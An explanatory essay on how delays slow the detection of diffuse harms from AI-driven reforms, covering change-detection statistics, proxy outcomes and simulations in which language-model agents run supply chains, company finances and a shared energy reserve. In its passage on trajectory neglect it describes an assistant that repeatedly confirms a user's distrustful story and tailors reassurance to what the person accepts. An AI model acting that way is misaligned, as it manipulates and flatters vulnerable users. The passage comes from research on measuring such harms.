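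The argument about prices matters less for a governing AI. An oil shortage raises the price of oil long before the oil runs out, but no market prices how well adults settle their quarrels, so the AI could not learn from prices that its schools were failing.

Meadows, Randers and Meadows never offered World3 as a forecast. They compare it to knowing that a ball thrown straight up will slow, stop and fall, though predicting how high it will go takes far more information. In one run they removed all physical limits by assuming technology that was unlimited, free, flawless and almost instant. Industrial output in 2080 was thirty times its level in 2000, and there was no collapse. They did not believe this result, but it shows that the collapse in the other runs comes from the limits this one removed.

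A model of this type can therefore show that the combination of growth, long delays and limits that erode tends to produce overshoot and collapse. It can't show when a collapse would happen, and its runs have no probabilities attached. Estimating the likelihood of collapse would require outside evidence that the real system has the same structure and roughly the same numbers.

### Reforms that nobody can repeal

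*Computation and the Human Predicament*, in American Scientist, describes another complaint about World3, that it is more complicated than its argument requires. A far smaller model is enough to show how a government can lose the ability to recover from overshoot. The numbers below are invented.

An AI enacts 100 reforms a year. After eight years an alarm shows that something in the programme is doing harm, and the AI immediately stops enacting reforms. Nobody knows which reforms are to blame, so the government begins to repeal them all, oldest first, at 50 a year. Reforms become entrenched after three years in force, when so many people and institutions depend on them that the government can no longer repeal them.

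When the alarm sounds, 800 reforms are in force. The 500 from the first five years are more than three years old and will stay for good. The other 300 reach their third anniversary over the next three years, 100 a year, while the government repeals 50 a year. It repeals 150 of them in time and the other 150 become permanent, so 650 of the 800 reforms stay.

| Case | Enacted | Permanent before the alarm | Permanent after the alarm | Stay for good |
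|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 reforms a year, 3-year window, 50 repeals a year | 800 | 500 | 150 | 650 |
| 20 reforms a year instead of 100 | 160 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 10-year window instead of 3 | 800 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| 10-year window and 100 repeals a year | 800 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In general, suppose the AI enacts r reforms a year, the alarm comes after T years, the government has W years in which to repeal each reform, and it can repeal m a year. The number that stay for good is the larger of

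r × (T − W) and r × T − m × W

or zero if both are negative. The first expression counts the reforms that became permanent before anyone knew there was a problem. The second subtracts everything the government can repeal before its last chance expires.

Slowing the AI to 20 reforms a year cuts the number of permanent reforms by 85%, but five-eighths of the reforms it enacts still become permanent, and slowing it further doesn't change that fraction. For no reforms to become permanent, the alarm has to come within three years at the slower pace and within eighteen months at the original pace. If a harm took 22 years to detect, as in the school case, 240 of the 440 reforms enacted at 20 a year would be permanent, even with a ten-year window.

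With a ten-year window and an alarm after eight years, nothing becomes permanent before the alarm, so the outcome depends on how fast the government can repeal. Repeal can be slower than enactment, because 80 repeals a year are enough to clear all 800 reforms in time.

These results depend on the assumptions to different degrees:

- **Reforms become permanent.** Without this assumption, none would stay. The government would simply need sixteen years to repeal all 800.
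- **The alarm takes eight years at any pace.** If 100 reforms a year did enough damage to raise the alarm after four years, 250 of 400 would stay.
- **Enactment stops at once.** If the AI took another year to stop, with repeals still starting at the alarm, 700 of 900 would stay.
- **The government starts with the oldest reforms.** If it started with the newest, 700 would stay, because more of the older ones would become permanent while they waited. But the oldest reforms may also be the hardest to repeal, since later ones build on them, and the model ignores this.
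- **Nobody knows which reforms are harmful.** Suppose one in a hundred is. If the government could identify all eight, it could repeal the three recent ones immediately, but the other five would already be permanent.

The assumption of an exact deadline matters more when the window is long. Suppose instead that a reform is equally likely to become permanent at any moment, and that this takes three years on average. Then 642 reforms stay instead of 650, so the main result barely changes. But with an average of ten years, 429 stay instead of 300, and if the government also repeals 100 a year, 361 stay instead of none. Some reforms become permanent early even when the average window is long, so the zero in the table depends on a guaranteed minimum window.

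The model also counts reforms without measuring the harm they do. Most of the 650 permanent reforms might be good ones that nobody would want to repeal. If one in a hundred were harmful, six or seven would do lasting damage.

### A model of pausing AI

In 2026 a research team published a system-dynamics model of how regulation might limit or pause AI development. The model is about governments restraining AI companies, so it applies only by analogy to an AI that governs. It has three layers. The first, reality, contains the technical and commercial forces that drive AI forward. These forces produce present and expected harms, which make up the second layer, perception. Perception feeds the third layer, response, where public concern, activism and industry lobbying shape national and international rules. The rules then affect reality by slowing development.

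The team built the model so that campaigners and policymakers could adjust it to match their own beliefs and see whether regulation would then catch up with AI. In a smaller version, capability grows at a × G a year and regulation at k × G, where G is the gap between AI capability and the regulation that limits it. The gap therefore changes at (a − k) × G a year. Capability levels off if k is greater than a, grows at a constant rate if they are equal, and grows exponentially if k is smaller.

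This rule holds if regulation responds to the gap immediately. If regulation responds after a delay D, the gap follows the same equation as a harm that feeds on itself, and no value of k works once a × D reaches 1. For a gap that would double every year without regulation, proportional regulation fails if the delay is longer than about seventeen months.

The team recommends shortening the delays between an incident and a regulatory response, which fits this result. The team also suggests that a strong public reaction could make up for warnings that get lost on the way to policymakers. A stronger reaction raises the gain of the feedback loop, which can cause overshoot or instability when delays are long, so this advice is safer once the delays are short.

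The team has not yet varied the model's parameters systematically to see which results still hold, which it describes as future work. The model runs on scales from 0 to 1, where an AI capability of 1 means full artificial general intelligence, and it replaces sudden, headline-making incidents with a smooth average rate. The team wrote its own beliefs about cause and effect into the model and revised them when the output looked implausible, so a plausible output is weak evidence that the model is right.

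## Statistics: how long a diffuse harm takes to detect

The repeal model assumed that the alarm sounds after eight years, and the school case allowed two years for statisticians to tell a small shift from ordinary variation. Both numbers were guesses. Statisticians have worked out how quickly anyone can detect a small change in noisy data. The delay depends on the size of the change relative to ordinary variation and on how many false alarms people will tolerate.

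### The fastest reliable alarm

Suppose a statistics office tracks the share of young adults who leave a job within a year. The share fluctuates for reasons unrelated to policy, and the *standard deviation* (SD) measures the size of these fluctuations. At some unknown time, a reform shifts the average by δ SDs. The office wants to detect the shift quickly without raising many false alarms, a problem statisticians call *quickest change detection*.

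The usual method is the *CUSUM*, or cumulative sum, which Page introduced in 1954. For each new observation x, measured in standard deviations from the old average, the office adds δx − δ²/2 to a running total, and it resets the total to zero whenever it goes negative. This score is the logarithm of the ratio of the observation's probability after the shift to its probability before the shift. Before the shift the score averages −δ²/2, so the total stays near zero. Afterwards it averages +δ²/2, so the total climbs, and the office raises the alarm when it crosses a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer wait.

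The average climb, δ²/2, is the *information* I that each observation carries. In 1971 Gary Lorden proved a limit on how fast any method can be, which *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, sets out. As false alarms become very rare, the best possible average delay in the worst case approaches

delay ≈ ln(γ) / I

where γ is the average number of periods between false alarms. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, credit Moustakides with proving that the CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's standard.

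*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula as the evidence needed to raise an alarm, ln(γ) units, divided by the average evidence from each observation, I. The paper applies it to detecting when a language model starts making things up. Each token (a word or piece of a word) carries about 3.5 units of evidence, so with one false alarm per 100 tokens, the formula gives a delay of 1.3 tokens.

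Diffuse harms give far weaker signals. A shift of 0.1 SD carries 0.005 units of information per period, 700 times less. With one false alarm per 1,000 periods, the formula gives a detection delay of 6.9 / 0.005, or about 1,400 periods. Halving the shift quarters the information and quadruples the delay, to about 5,500 periods. If the office publishes its figures monthly, detection takes about 115 years for the larger shift and 460 for the smaller.

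These figures are too long, because the formula is accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare. The tutorial *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) gives a similar warning about a closely related method. Zhang, Rodosthenous and Hadjiliadis (2014), in *Robustness of the N-CUSUM stopping rule in a Wiener disorder problem*, give exact expressions for a CUSUM with threshold h and continuous observation:

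γ = (2/δ²) × (e^h − h − 1)

delay = (2/δ²) × (e^(−h) + h − 1)

For a 0.1 SD shift and one false alarm per 1,000 periods, the threshold h is 2.09 and the delay is about 240 periods. The logarithm formula overestimates the delay here because a shift this small would produce only 5 units of evidence in 1,000 periods, so the threshold can be low.

| Shift | Periods between false alarms | Logarithm formula | Exact delay |
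|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 SD | 1,000 | 1,400 | 240 |
| 0.05 SD | 1,000 | 5,500 | 430 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,000,000 | 2,800 | 1,500 |
| 0.05 SD | 1,000,000 | 11,000 | 4,900 |

The top two rows apply to a government that watches one number, but a governing AI would probably watch thousands. If it tracked 1,000 unrelated indicators and allowed one false alarm per 1,000 periods overall, each indicator could give only one per million periods, so the bottom two rows would apply.

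In those rows, a harm half as large does more damage before anyone notices it. Multiplying size by delay gives 245 SD-periods for the smaller harm and 150 for the larger. With the looser alarm, the totals are about equal, at 22 and 24.

We can use the same expressions to check the two years allowed for detection in the school case. If the office surveys 26-year-olds once a year and accepts one false alarm a century, a drop of 2 SD takes about two years to detect, a drop of 1 SD six, and a drop of 0.5 SD fifteen. Two years was therefore optimistic for adults who are only "slightly worse" at working together. With a 0.5 SD drop, the total delay would be 43 years instead of 30. Surveying more people would reduce sampling variation, but not the variation from recessions and other real changes.

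Lorden's standard is pessimistic, since it assumes that the shift comes at the worst moment, after the most misleading data. The review *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes Pollak's milder standard, which averages over the earlier data and leads to the same logarithm formula. Moustakides argued in *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) that Lorden's standard fits better when the events that trigger the change also show up in the data. This applies to a governing AI, because it changes policy in response to what it observes. If it reforms the schools after a bad year, the reform begins just when the figures are unusual.

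All this assumes that the office knows roughly what it is looking for. Lorden also built methods that approach the limit without knowing the size of the shift in advance, but they work only if the office is measuring something that the harm affects.

### Harms that grow while the government watches

A harm that builds up as reforms accumulate is faint at first and gets easier to see. Liang and colleagues extended Lorden's limit to changes of this kind. They add up the information that has arrived since the change began, instead of dividing ln(γ) by a fixed I. The shortest possible delay is approximately the time this total takes to reach ln(γ).

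Their worked example is a harm that grows exponentially. Applying their theorem to steady growth gives a *derived approximation*, which nobody has tested on governments. If the harm grows by s standard deviations per period, its level after t periods is st. The observation at that point carries s²t²/2 units of information, and the total since the start is about s²t³/6. Setting this equal to ln(γ) gives the time to detection T, the level the harm has reached by then, and the exposure, which is the sum of the harm over the whole wait:

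T = (6 ln γ)^(1/3) × s^(−2/3)

level = sT = (6 ln γ)^(1/3) × s^(1/3)

exposure = sT²/2 = ½ × (6 ln γ)^(2/3) × s^(−1/3)

A harm that grows at one-eighth the rate takes four times as long to detect. It is half as large when detected, but the total exposure by then is twice as great.

*Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection* (2015) gives a proof for a closely related problem, in which several sensors start to drift. The delay has the same form: the logarithm of the false-alarm interval, divided by an information constant and raised to a fractional power. The sensors' information adds up, so a truly diffuse harm can be detected sooner. If eight indicators with independent noise all drift at the same rate, the wait is half as long as with one. There is no such gain when a harm moves only one indicator among many. For that case, Zhang and colleagues proved that running a separate CUSUM on each indicator,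 and sounding the alarm when any one crosses its threshold, is close to the best possible method when false alarms are rare.

The steady-growth formulas have the same weakness as the logarithm formula. For a fixed false-alarm interval, a slower harm needs a somewhat lower threshold, as the exact CUSUM delays showed. If the harm grows one-eighth as fast, the wait is therefore at most four times as long, the exposure at most doubles, and the level reached falls by at least half. If false alarms are frequent enough, the exposure may not rise at all.

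For a harm that grows exponentially, the detection delay is roughly inversely proportional to the growth rate, and a stricter limit on false alarms adds little to it. Liang and colleagues' formula for the delay contains the logarithm of a logarithm, so moving from one false alarm per thousand periods to one per million adds half a doubling time, or two and a half years for a harm that doubles every five years.

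Some signals fade instead. People may get used to a worse service and stop reporting that it is bad, even though it still harms them. Liang and colleagues show that detection can still work if the information in each observation declines slowly enough. Their guarantee fails if that information declines in inverse proportion to time, because the total evidence then grows only logarithmically. A satisfaction survey might never detect a harm that people adapt to quickly.

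### When slowing down helps

Suppose each reform adds a little to the same harm. If an AI makes reforms eight times more slowly, the harm also grows eight times more slowly. Whether this helps depends on what happens when the government stops making reforms.

Slowing down helps when the harm is permanent, as with soil that has blown away or contaminants that never break down, because the harm under the slower AI stops at half the level it reaches under the faster one, or less.

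If the harm ends when the reforms do, slowing down can increase the total damage. Suppose a series of small rule changes makes people wait longer for hospital appointments, and repealing the rules restores the old waiting times at once. The damage is all the extra waiting before the repeal. Under the slower AI, people wait a little less at any given moment, but the extra waiting lasts up to four times as long, and the total can be up to twice as large.

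These results apply to a harm that is visible, however faintly, from its first day. Many slow harms give no signal for a fixed latency, like the twenty years in the school case. The harm that accumulates in that time equals speed multiplied by latency, so an eightfold slowdown cuts that harm to an eighth. The table applies the same approximation to both kinds of harm, with monthly figures and one false alarm per 1,000 months. Exposure is in SD-months and includes harm that nobody can see yet.

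| | Grows 0.01 SD a month | Grows 0.00125 SD a month |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible from the start** | | |
| Months to detection | 75 | 298 |
| Level reached | 0.75 SD | 0.37 SD |
| Exposure | 28 | 56 |
| **Hidden for 240 months first** | | |
| Months to detection | 315 | 538 |
| Level reached | 3.15 SD | 0.67 SD |
| Exposure | 495 | 181 |

With a twenty-year latency, the slower pace reduces both the level and the exposure. An eightfold slowdown reduces the exposure whenever the latency is longer than about two-thirds of the time it would take to detect the faster harm once it is visible. In this example, the threshold is four years. Time spent finding the cause and deciding what to do has the same effect as latency if the AI keeps making reforms in the meantime.

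For the school reform and others like it, the case for going slowly is strong even if the damage could be undone completely. When a reform's harms would show up immediately and end on repeal, making the change at full speed and watching closely is better. A governing AI would often not know which kind of reform it was dealing with.

### Finding which change did it

A CUSUM can show that an average has moved, but not why. If the AI makes 10,000 nationwide reforms in one year, measuring the average more precisely doesn't help find the harmful ones.

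Giving different regions different reforms helps researchers separate the reforms' effects. If each region receives a random half of the reforms, researchers can estimate the effect of one reform by comparing the regions that have it with those that don't, because the other reforms roughly cancel out. Separating every effect this way takes more regions than reforms, so 400 regions would not be enough to separate 10,000 effects.

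Fewer regions are enough if almost all the reforms are harmless. Suppose exactly one of the 10,000 does damage and the results contain no noise. Researchers could number the reforms in binary, which takes fourteen digits, and use fourteen regions. The first region gets every reform whose first digit is one, the second gets every reform whose second digit is one, and so on. The damaged regions then show which digits of the harmful reform's number are ones.

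If one reform in a hundred is harmful, as in the first section's example, researchers have to identify 100 harmful reforms among 10,000 at once. Even if each region gave a perfect yes-or-no result, they would need at least 800 regions, because fewer results cannot distinguish all the possible sets of 100. Real results are noisy, so they would need many more.

Noise also makes some harmless reforms look harmful. If researchers tested each reform separately at the usual 5% level, they would wrongly flag about 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Even if they caught all 100 harmful reforms, about five out of six flagged reforms would be harmless. A stricter test would avoid most of these false positives but would also miss more of the harmful reforms.

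Staggered introduction, in which a reform reaches some regions years before others, provides a comparison group without permanently excluding anyone. In the school case the gap has to be long. If half the regions changed their schools fifteen years after the rest, people turning 26 in the late regions in year twenty would have left school before the reform arrived, and could serve as an untreated comparison group. With a one-year gap, nearly all of them would have gone through the new schools too. Families also move between regions, and teachers copy methods that seem to work elsewhere, so the comparison weakens over time.

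Even when only one thing has changed, it can be hard to tell whether the change caused a harm if people choose how much they are exposed to it. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of someone who becomes more isolated while using an AI assistant. The assistant may have caused the isolation, the person may have turned to the assistant because they were isolated, or both may be true.

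Fang and colleagues ran a four-week experiment comparing different ways of interacting with a chatbot and different types of conversation. None of these made a significant difference to the outcomes measured, but people who chose to use the chatbot more tended to do worse. The researchers had not randomised the amount of use, so they could not tell whether heavier use was the cause. This problem would seldom arise for a governing AI, because taxes, curricula and policing rules are mostly compulsory.

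### Early proxies for late outcomes

A government can shorten the wait for a slow outcome by measuring something earlier that predicts it. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang developed a way to combine several early measures into one prediction, which they call a *surrogate index*. Researchers use older records of both early and late outcomes to estimate which late outcome usually follows each combination of early ones. They then predict the late outcomes of people in a new experiment from their early ones. The difference between the average predictions for the treated and untreated groups is the estimated long-term effect.

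The economists tested the index on a job-training experiment in California that had followed its participants for years. The index's predictions, based on participants' employment soon after the training, came close to the programme's actual long-run effect on employment.

The method works if the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early measures, and if the link between the early measures and the late outcome is the same in the new experiment as in the old records. Job training fits these conditions well because having a job this year is closely related to having one several years later.

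The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the standard example of a misleading proxy. Heart-attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress irregular beats. The trial randomised patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed, so the proxy had improved in all of them. Patients who stayed on the drugs died at a higher rate than those who switched to a placebo. The drugs affected survival in a way that the heartbeat measure did not capture.

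The school reform could fail in the same way. Suppose that in the old schools, test scores 1 SD higher went with 10 more points on a measure of adult success. The reform raises scores by 0.2 SD, so the index predicts a gain of 2 points. If the lost practice at working together lowers adult success by 3 points, the true effect is a loss of 1 point, and the prediction has the wrong sign. The old link between scores and success may also have depended on what children learned in class alongside the tested material. If so, higher scores from tutoring would add less to adult success than the index predicts.

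A governing AI that chose reforms by their surrogate index might make such errors more common, because it would favour reforms that raise the early measures by any route, including routes missing from the old records. As with the Smith predictor, it would learn of the error only when the late outcomes arrived.

Researchers can make proxies safer to use by checking them against past reforms whose long-term results are known, as the job-training test did, and by adding measures close to the suspected damage, such as how children settle arguments in the playground. But CAST shows that a strong link between a proxy and an outcome is not enough to make the proxy reliable, and a new kind of reform has no past cases to check the proxy against.

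### When every step passes its test

Governments and companies usually test changes one at a time. Li and colleagues argue that this can miss harms that come from a sequence, a problem they call *trajectory neglect*. They write about repeated use of AI assistants, but the argument extends by analogy to a series of reforms.

Their example is a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule. Over many conversations, though, the assistant may keep confirming the same story, learn which explanations the person accepts and tailor its reassurance to them. A reviewer would find nothing wrong by reading any single reply, or by sampling a long conversation but judging only the final answer.

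Diffuse harms take long to detect partly because each reply provides only weak evidence. Suppose an assistant's replies are on average 0.1 SD too agreeable, and a test flags the most agreeable 1% of normal replies. The test will flag 1.3% of this assistant's replies, which is barely above the normal rate. Averaged over 1,000 replies, the same bias is more than three times the standard error and easy to detect.

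Adding up scores for separate replies can't detect harms that depend on the order and combination of the replies, because every reply could get a perfect score. Li and colleagues point out that repeating an answer can make it seem more credible, that a request can become more persuasive once trust has developed, and that details shared on separate occasions can reveal more when combined. Reforms can cause harm in the same way. A government might cut a bus route after checking that patients could still use the local clinic, and later close the clinic after checking that they could travel to the next town. Each check might be sound when made, but people without cars would have no way to see a doctor.

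Li and colleagues say accumulating harms get less attention than sudden ones because they are less visible, their causes are harder to establish, and they are harder to measure. Measurement is difficult partly because researchers must first choose an outcome, a baseline and a length of time. Averages can also hide severe harm to one group.

The CUSUM expressions show roughly how much that last difficulty matters. Suppose a harm affects only a tenth of the population, and the average over everyone moves by 0.1 SD. If all the variation comes from sampling and the alarm is set to allow one false alarm per 1,000 periods, an office watching the average would take about 240 periods to detect the harm. An office that knew which tenth to watch would need about 60. An office that had to search 1,000 separate groups would need a stricter alarm for each one and would take about 200, hardly faster than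 watching the average. Li and colleagues similarly point out that a careless search through subgroups produces unreliable findings.

This position paper doesn't claim that repeated use of AI is harmful. It cites a three-week study in which a flattering assistant affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their real-world social interactions, and a week-long study in which AI companions reduced loneliness right after use. Neither study lasted long enough to show what happens over years.

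Li and colleagues recommend testing whole histories of use, varying the order of requests, the pauses between sessions and the assistant's memory settings. Simulated users can help to find suspicious patterns, but only studies of people can show that people become distressed or dependent. Li and colleagues argue that the amount of evidence should depend on the role, so that a tool for one isolated task needs far less than a permanent personal adviser. This is their reply to companies that may object that such research is slow and delays useful products. An AI that governs would need among the most evidence, and studies of it would take as long as the harms take to develop.

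Following people over time also means keeping records about them. Li and colleagues warn that the search for harmful patterns must not justify unlimited surveillance, and they recommend collecting little data, keeping it briefly and asking for consent. Those limits would lengthen some detection delays, since a government that deletes its records after two years can't use them to link an adult's problems to their time at school.

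## Experiments with people and AI agents who control delayed systems

Researchers test how well people and AI systems cope with delay by putting them in charge of simulated businesses, where a year passes in minutes.

### The beer game

The best-known of these simulations is the beer game, which dates from the 1960s and is still popular in business schools. Four players run a supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory, and each week every player decides how many cases of beer to order from the next player up the chain. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a version played by AI agents, in which an order takes a week to reach the supplier and the beer takes two more weeks to arrive. A case in storage costs 0.50 a week and a case owed to a customer costs 1.00. The players can't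 talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

Customers buy four cases a week for four weeks and eight a week from then on. That single change causes large swings in orders, and the swings grow at each step up the supply chain. Researchers call this the *bullwhip effect*.

Much of it comes from players who forget what they have already ordered. Suppose a retailer sells 8 cases a week and is 12 cases short. She orders 20, which is 8 to cover sales and 12 to fill the gap. Nothing extra arrives for the next two weeks, so the gap remains and she orders 20 each week. When the first 20 cases arrive and close the gap, the two later orders on their way include 24 cases she doesn't need. Her supplier sees orders jump from 8 to 20 and then fall to nothing.

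John Sterman of MIT studied this mistake in 1989 with the beer game. *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (Sterman, 1989) describes a second experiment, which used a simulated economy where new factories arrive only after a construction delay. He argued that people overlook the side effects of their own decisions and underestimate the time between an action and its result. *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets* (Paich and Sterman, 1992) lists both experiments among those in which people usually did worse than the best possible play, and sometimes worse than a simple rule. Long and colleagues also cite a 2006 experiment by Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue, who removed the usual commercial causes of the bullwhip effect and still found it. Croson and Donohue attributed part of the effect to players giving too little weight to goods on order.

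### Practice without understanding

Sterman's players might have done better with practice. Paich and Sterman tested this on 122 MIT students, most of them MBA candidates. Each student launched a product and set its price and target production capacity every three months for ten simulated years. Sales grew quickly as buyers told other people about the product, then fell once most potential customers had bought it. New capacity took a year on average to arrive, so students had to stop expanding while sales were still rising.

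One fairly typical student kept raising his capacity target until the sixteenth quarter, although orders had peaked in the twelfth. His capacity peaked just as orders hit their lowest point. With losses of $475 million, he wrote "fire the CEO" in his log.

Paich and Sterman compared the students with a naive rule that projected sales to keep growing at their current rate and set prices 25% above cost. The rule did not account for markets filling up, yet it earned more than the students in 87% of the games.

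Each student played five games, in markets that differed in the strength of word of mouth and in how often buyers replaced the product. Average profit rose from 13% of the rule's in the first game to 63% in the fifth, though it had stopped rising by then. But the students' performance in the difficult markets did not improve relative to the easy ones. Paich and Sterman analysed which information the students used and found that the students had mostly learned how large the market was likely to become, which is of little help in a different market. In later games they started with higher expectations and paid less attention to current sales, but they still barely responded to growth.

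That experiment varied the strength of the feedback and kept the delay fixed. Diehl (1989), in *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, varied both. His subjects tried to hold a stock at its target while their own actions altered the disturbance they were trying to counteract. They did worse when the feedback was stronger, but he could not show any effect of the length of the delay. Diehl and Sterman (1995), in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, studied the same two factors, and many other experiments with similar games report that longer delays worsen performance. Both results are consistent with control theory, because a delay does little damage when the response is weak.

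Delay also interferes with learning, the subject of *Effects of feedback delay on learning* (Sterman, Rahmandad and Repenning, 2009). *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, a study in the journal Organization Science, makes the stronger claim that learners can settle on an inferior strategy. Suppose, for example, that a city alternates between five years of cutting road repairs and five years of doing them, and the effects on the roads take five years to appear. The roads are then bad whenever the city is repairing them and good whenever it isn't. If officials judge each year's policy by that year's roads, they will conclude that repairs are useless, and further cycles will make them more confident.

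### AI agents in the same game

Long and colleagues put an AI agent in each of the four positions. Each agent was a copy of a large language model that read its stock, its unfilled orders and the latest order from the position below, and answered with a number. The researchers compared the agents with teams from classes of more than 100 students at Georgia Tech. The table shows the average cost of a twenty-week game, without and with a spending limit for each agent.

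| Players | No spending cap | With spending cap |
|---|---|---|
| Student teams, mean | 3,207 | |
| Student teams, median | 1,735 | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11,743 | |
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,351 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,608 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 2,080 | 1,235 |
| Qwen | 728 | 708 |

Newer models did much better. Costs were 70% lower with GPT-5 mini than with GPT-4o mini, and 82% lower with Llama 4 than with Llama 3.3. One of the smallest models performed best (it is listed as Qwen-3 4B in the body of the paper and as Qwen2.5 3B in the appendix). With a spending cap and access to customer demand, its average cost was 652, 80% below the students' mean.

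The students' mean is a weak standard, though, because a few teams did very badly and raised it, even after Long and colleagues excluded one team that had spent 208,920. The best AI set-up spent 62% less than the median team. The best student team spent 695.50, only slightly more than that set-up's average, and the median student team beat GPT-5 mini when the model had neither a cap nor extra information.

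More information did not always help. Telling agents what customers were buying cut costs for every model tested, by 7% to 38%. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but the more advanced models did worse with these additions than with current demand alone. Information about goods on order, which the human players tended to forget, helped the agents little and often made the swings worse.

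Chopra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Ripple Effect Protocol*, had more success with a different kind of information. Their agents, which ran on Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, told their neighbours in the chain how they would change their orders if conditions changed. The chain's costs were 42% lower than when agents sent ordinary messages explaining each order, and it settled within three or four rounds of a jump in demand, compared with more than ten. The researchers ran only three to five trials of each set-up.

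### The same situation, different decisions

The agents' costs varied widely between runs, which averages don't show. Long and colleagues ran a longer, 25-week game thirty times with the same instructions and customers. GPT-5 mini's average cost was 3,927, but its worst run cost 8,644. Llama 4's average was 4,026, and its worst run cost 8,912.

Small differences between runs grew as they moved up the chain and as the weeks passed. This happened even when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so the agents created the variation themselves. Long and colleagues call this *agent bullwhip*. They found that asking the model for each order 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer made no real difference. They concluded that the problem came mainly from how the agents made decisions, such as overreacting to shortages or neglecting goods on order, and less from chance. A government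 that ran several copies of an AI and followed the majority could have the same problem.

They report no experiment that varies the delivery time, but their mathematical model shows how it would matter. Each player in the model forecasts demand, giving a weight w to the latest order and the rest to the previous forecast, and aims to have N weeks of forecast demand in stock or on order. N is usually the delivery time plus one week. At each step up the chain, the variance of orders is multiplied by at least

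1 + 2Nw + 2N²w² / (2 − w)

If w is 0.2 and deliveries take two weeks, this factor is 2.6, and the factory's orders have at least 46 times the variance of customers' purchases. With four-week deliveries, the factor is 4.1 and the variance is at least 286 times as large. An agent's own inconsistencies grow by the same factor as they pass up the chain. The model allows negative orders, which the real game does not, so the exact numbers matter less than the direction of the effect.

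### What a spending cap did

The cap gave each agent a fixed budget for the game. This stopped agents from placing enormous orders in response to a shortage, but didn't improve their judgement. In the twenty-week game, the cap cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama 4. It made little difference to Qwen, which rarely placed such orders.

The limit also helped Qwen in the 25-week game. Long and colleagues set it at twice the total customer demand and compared it with training the model on simulated supply chains.

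| Qwen-3 4B, 25-week game | Average cost | Worst of 30 runs | Standard deviation, as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Spending cap | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The cap made the agents about as consistent as training did and cost almost nothing, but training saved more money. Adding the cap to the trained model brought only a small further gain.

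The cap limited total spending over the game, whereas a rate limit restricts how much may change per unit of time. Setting it also required knowing roughly how much beer customers would buy. Long and colleagues warn that a limit set too high gives little protection, while one set too low stops agents from responding to real changes in demand. A government would find it harder to choose the right level, because nobody can count how many reforms a country needs.

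The training used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model plays repeatedly and its developers adjust it towards the decisions that led to lower costs. One model learned from the experience of all four positions, and a copy of it then played each one. This worked much better than training a separate model for each position on that position's costs alone. Separate training left the chain doing worse than no training. By analogy, if a government trained a health AI on health spending and a housing AI on housing spending, each could pass its costs to the other.

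AI agents can also learn through training to handle a delay, at least when they can play the whole game many times and see its full cost. Itkin's learning regulator, which had only stale information, didn't restore stability.

### Running a company for eleven years

In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested longer-term planning by asking eleven language models to manage the finances of a simulated lending company for 132 months. Each month an agent could update the company's accounts, try to raise money or do nothing. Any money raised took one to six months to arrive, and the simulation ended if the company ran out of cash.

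Only 16% of the AI runs lasted the full 132 months, while two finance professionals succeeded every time. GPT-5.4 (2026) survived none of its runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) a fifth, and Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) half. The best AI model was the small Qwen3.5-9B (2026), which survived 80% of its runs, compared with 20% for a version more than forty times its size. This ranking is uncertain because each model had only about five runs.

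Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the economy turned bad. The professionals had built up cash in the first twenty months, before they needed it. They also updated the accounts in 94% of months, while GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99% of them. In one failed run, it studied the company at the start, relied on increasingly old information for more than two years, and then stayed disengaged until the money ran out. Qwen's larger model made repeated forecasts but never updated the accounts, and it tried to raise money only when it was nearly out of cash.

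In these runs, the agents caused much of the delay themselves. They could get fresh information, but doing so used up their only action for the month. A governing AI would face the same choice if it could either make new reforms or check the effects of old ones, but not both.

The human result needs some caution because the two professionals who played the simulation may have helped check it beforehand, and so already known it. Han and colleagues say that two experts, with more than 8 and more than 14 years of experience, checked the simulation's finances, and the two players had the same lengths of experience.

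### Draining a shared reserve

The agents in the next experiment could see the damage as it happened. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of the same model a shared reserve of electricity. Each copy produced spare power by day, but not enough to cover its needs at night. It could store power, give some to the reserve, use less or draw from the reserve. The reserve refilled fastest when half full, and once empty, it refilled only if agents contributed. The agents were told to keep their own electricity supply going and warned that heavy use could reduce what was available to everyone later. They could not communicate.

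The models were GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, all released in 2026. When the reserve could refill as fast as the agents needed, all three kept it healthy. When demand exceeded the fastest possible refill rate by 20%, 29 of 30 runs emptied the reserve within 24 rounds. At least 93% of the resulting shortfall came in the second half of the game.

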